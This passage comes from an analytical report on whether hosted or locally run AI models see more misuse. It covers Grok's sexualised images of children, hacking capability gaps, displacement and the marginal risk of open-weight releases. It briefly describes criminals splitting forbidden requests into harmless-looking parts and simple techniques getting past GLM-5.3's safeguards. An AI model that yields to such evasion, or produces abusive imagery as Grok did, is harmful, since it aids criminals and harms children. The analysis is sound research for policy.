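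| Input | Range | Midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images that sexualised children | 0.505% | 0.505% | Measured in a random sample |
| Share of those that would meet the IWF's criminal standard | 5% to 80% | 20% | Assumed |
| Share of such public images that the sampling method covers | About 100% | 100% | Measured, by design |
| Criminal AI-generated still images the IWF found | 4,586 | 4,586 | Measured |
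| Share of those made on local models | 50% to 100% | 71% | Assumed; the upper end is a limit |
| All images made on local models in 2025 | 50 million to 20 billion | 1 billion | Assumed |
| Share of criminal local images that the IWF found | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% | Assumed |

The second row is needed because the Center's category included swimwear, whereas the IWF counts only criminal material. At the midpoints, Grok produced about 1,010 criminal images per million, and the IWF's count implies 3.2 per million for local models. Grok's recorded rate is therefore 311 times the local one, but local models would have the higher rate if the IWF finds fewer than one in 311 of the criminal images people make locally.

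The same calculation puts the true ratio between 0.005 and 18. This range is even wider than the one for hacking, although the hosted data are much better. Knowing exactly how many of Grok's images were criminal would narrow it by less than half, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many images people make on their own machines and how many of the criminal ones the IWF finds.

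Even a precise answer would apply only to Grok's public account during an 11-day surge in abuse. Most hosted image generators probably had much lower rates at the time.

### When to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when an estimate is too uncertain to use. They sort evidence into four tiers:

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source gives the figure |
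| 2 | Combined proxies | Several partial sources together support an estimate |
| 3 | Expert judgement | No public data support even a rough figure, but experts can agree on a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstention | The plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or experts can't agree |

A comparison between deployment modes gets the evidence tier of its weakest input, so excellent data on hosted use can't compensate for a guess about local use. The researchers regard declining to make a comparison as a finding in its own right, because policymakers can learn from it which data are missing.

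The scheme is designed to compare two periods, and it works well for accidents. American regulators recorded 537 self-driving vehicle crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven, estimated from proxies, rose about 3.3-fold. Crashes per mile therefore fell, as they did in 91% of the researchers' simulated draws. Operators must report such crashes, but attackers have no equivalent duty to report misuse.

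The rule rejects both examples when applied to deployment modes. In the hacking case, the rule would allow the tenfold range in the number of hackers using Claude and the 25-fold range in the number of local users. But the number of local hackers depends on both the expected count and the detection probability, which together give a range of about 215-fold. In the imagery case, the number of images people make locally has a 400-fold range, and the number of criminal ones has a range of about 105-fold, just over the limit.

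These ranges are also illustrative, and no panel of experts has endorsed them, so the examples wouldn't qualify for tier 3 even if the ranges were narrower. A panel might well choose wider ranges.

An estimate can pass the rule and still not settle the ranking. If better forensic work narrowed the local detection probability in the hacking case to a tenfold range, the number of local hackers would have a range of about 37-fold, and every input would pass. But the true ratio would still have a range of about 250-fold, which could easily include one. Mengesha and colleagues address this problem with a second rule of thumb, that the difference an analyst wants to detect should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it.

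### Preference or blindness

Because the data can't settle how the deployment modes rank, people interpret the same record in opposite ways. One view is that hosted cases dominate because criminals prefer stronger models. The best evidence for this view comes from criminals' own discussions, where they have no reason to please a provider. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum members of all skill levels exploring self-hosted models to avoid bans and moderation, and mostly finding them disappointing. Forum members estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools, who had good reason to want an unmonitored model, called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive".

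A test of RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source framework for finding and exploiting software flaws, supported the same conclusion. With commercial models, RAPTOR could produce working C code for about three cents per flaw, while its developers marked local models run through Ollama as "often broken". The thriving trade in stolen API keys also fits this view, as does Google's finding that Xanthorox, a supposedly self-hosted toolkit, relied on commercial models.

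This evidence dates from early 2026 or before, and open-weight models have improved greatly since then. It also comes largely from less skilled criminals. Check Point Research notes that the most capable developers, who are best able to run a model themselves, leave far fewer traces on forums.

The opposing view is that the record contains few local cases because nobody can see them. Kim (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biological risks for policymakers, that there is "typically no way to know" if someone plans an attack with a downloaded model. On this view, the record would look much the same whether local misuse were rare or common.

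This argument is largely right if detection is as rare as its supporters believe. Suppose that observers record one in 1,000 local hacking operations. The chance that they record none in a year would be 90% if there were 100 operations and 37% if there were 1,000. An empty record is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely with the smaller number, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of how many operations took place.

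The difficulty of observing local misuse is a good reason to reject a low estimate of it, but it does not support a high one. Showing that local misuse is widespread requires evidence from places where some of it is visible, such as seized computers, attackers' exposed servers or the forums the IWF has examined. There is a fair amount of such evidence for abusive imagery but only a few cases for hacking, including one in which a suspected Chinese espionage group installed open-weight models on its victims' cloud systems.

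### Rates, interruptions and severity

Even if we knew both misuse rates, the mode with the higher rate might cause less harm. A provider can stop misuse before it does any damage, and some models enable more serious crimes than others:

harm per user = misuse rate × share not interrupted × average damage

Suppose that 0.2% of hosted users and 0.1% of local users attempt an attack. The provider stops 60% of the hosted attempts, and each completed attack causes $50,000 of damage with the hosted model and $40,000 with the weaker local one. The harm is then 0.002 × 0.4 × 50,000 = $40 per hosted user and 0.001 × 1 × 40,000 = $40 per local user, even though the hosted misuse rate is twice as high.

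Records of hosted and local misuse also differ because providers can interrupt attacks. A provider's list includes people it banned before they reached a victim, while evidence of local misuse often comes from a victim's computer after the damage is done. A count of 793 hosted hackers therefore includes failed attempts, most of which would be missing from a list compiled from break-ins. But a ban or refusal does not always end an attack. The covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help.

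The severity of misuse depends partly on what the model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best recent open-weight models performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

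In AISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker because it used fewer simulated networks, and these lacked active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

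Later measurements are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many cybersecurity tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with 157 for a closed model from March, 162 for one from April and 171 for the best closed models, but warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

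Gaps in general ability may be smaller. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

| Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
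| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Broadly unchanged since July |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open-weight model |

A gap of a few months can matter a great deal when models are improving quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, also tested the models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models developed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 developed no exploits of that kind.

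However, the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and criminals can't do that. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop the testers from attempting attacks. For someone choosing a model to misuse, the relevant comparison is between an open-weight model and a closed model with its safeguards on. A criminal may get more help from a weaker model if the stronger one refuses.

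The gap also matters less for crimes that don't need the best model. An open-weight model six months behind can write a convincing romance scam, and stronger models may add little. The potential for more severe harm is therefore a better reason to worry about hosted models in sophisticated hacking than in ordinary fraud.

### Displacement

Displacement is the movement of misuse from a watched deployment mode to a less watched one. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave hosted closed models if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if most attacks no longer need the strongest models.

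The first condition may already hold for some tasks. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time, and Claude cost about 45 times as much per task ($12.50 against $0.28). These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices for hosted access. Running such a large model privately requires buying or renting powerful hardware, so the figures are a better reason to expect movement to hosted open-weight models than to local ones.

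Direct evidence of movement between deployment modes is mixed. The security company Flashpoint collected over 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026 and described "a profound operational shift" as criminals gained easy access to open-source AI. But one seller can write thousands of posts, and criminals can use open-source AI through a company's API. Flashpoint also sells threat intelligence, so it has an interest in finding dramatic changes. The IWF has more specific evidence that some forums tell members to avoid cloud services for fear of being traced.

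However, Check Point Research found in early 2026 that forum members who disliked the restrictions on commercial models mostly looked for ways around them instead of running models on their own hardware. They recommended less restrictive providers and split forbidden requests into harmless-looking parts. Whether restrictions push people to local models may therefore depend on the crime. People who make abusive images can use models that run on an ordinary computer, and they risk severe penalties if a company keeps their prompts, while hackers have had more to lose by giving up the strongest models.

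Displacement can make recorded misuse fall while total misuse stays the same or rises. The table returns to the earlier example, in which observers recorded 30% of hosted misuse and 1% of local misuse:

| Situation | Hosted misusers | Local misusers | Total | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 302 |
| 500 people switch to local models | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 157 |
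| The same, and 300 new people misuse local models | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 160 |

In the second row, recorded misuse falls by 48% while total misuse stays the same. In the third, recorded misuse falls by 47% even though total misuse rises by a quarter. A provider that had just introduced stricter safeguards might take either drop as proof that the safeguards had worked.

Stricter safeguards can also reduce crime, since some offenders will give up and others will get less useful help elsewhere. To distinguish this from displacement, analysts need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the deployment mode. If bans fell by half after a provider tightened its safeguards and victim surveys found just as much fraud as before, displacement would be a plausible explanation. But a survey could detect a real reduction only if AI played a part in a large share of fraud, and the amount of fraud can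 change for many other reasons.

### What an open release adds

A third position is that policy should depend on marginal risk rather than misuse rates. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), defining marginal risk as the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They said an assessment should also consider existing defences and how easily people could build new ones. When they reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, they found that most had not compared open models with existing tools, so the evidence couldn't show how much risk open models added.

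Suppose that 1,000 people each commit one fraud with a newly released model, and 900 of them would have committed the same fraud with a hosted model or no AI at all. The release has added 100 frauds. If five groups also each use the model for a break-in they could not otherwise have managed, the release has added all five break-ins. Fraud is 200 times as common as break-ins among the model's users but accounts for only 20 times as many added crimes, and the break-ins may do far more damage.

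Displaced offenders can still add harm because no provider interrupts them. If a provider would have stopped 30% of the 900 fraudsters, the release has added another 270 completed frauds. An estimate of marginal risk therefore has to include the effect of monitoring, though it can leave out the misuse rate.

The argument has become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. This is close to the comparison Kapoor and colleagues asked for, between what a criminal can do with an open model and with a closed one.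 Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. They acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Their tests show what attackers could do with GLM-5.3, but not how many have done so.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert wrote that even if Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had leaked in April, the result would have looked more like an acceleration of existing risks than a step change. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming.

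Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it. Tests of a model's ability can therefore overstate the harm its release adds.

The lack of visible change after the release is reasonable evidence against the most alarming predictions, since people would notice if attackers crippled a country's hospitals or banks. It is much weaker evidence against thousands of smaller break-ins, which victims may not discover for months and investigators may never link to a model. The October attacks don't show that open weights increased hacking. Closed models were improving at the same time, and both attackers and defenders were using them, so a rise in hacking after the release could have had another cause.

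The baseline also changes with every release. Lawfare argued in July 2026 that freely available models were already "extremely useful" for various hacking tasks. If so, another model of similar ability adds little, because criminals can use the earlier ones. A developer could defend every release in a series this way, even if each model was slightly stronger than the last and together they added a great deal. To measure their combined effect, an analyst would have to compare the latest model with what criminals could have used if none of the series had come out.

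Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake", since developers can't withdraw published weights. The argument is stronger for severe harms than for common ones. If a release turns out to have added some fraud, banks and police can respond as cases appear, but no one can undo a catastrophic attack. Supporters of open release can reply that restrictions also hurt defenders, who use the same models and in some cases can't send sensitive data to an outside company. Weighing the two sides requires an estimate of added harm, which can't be derived from the number of hosted and local cases on record.
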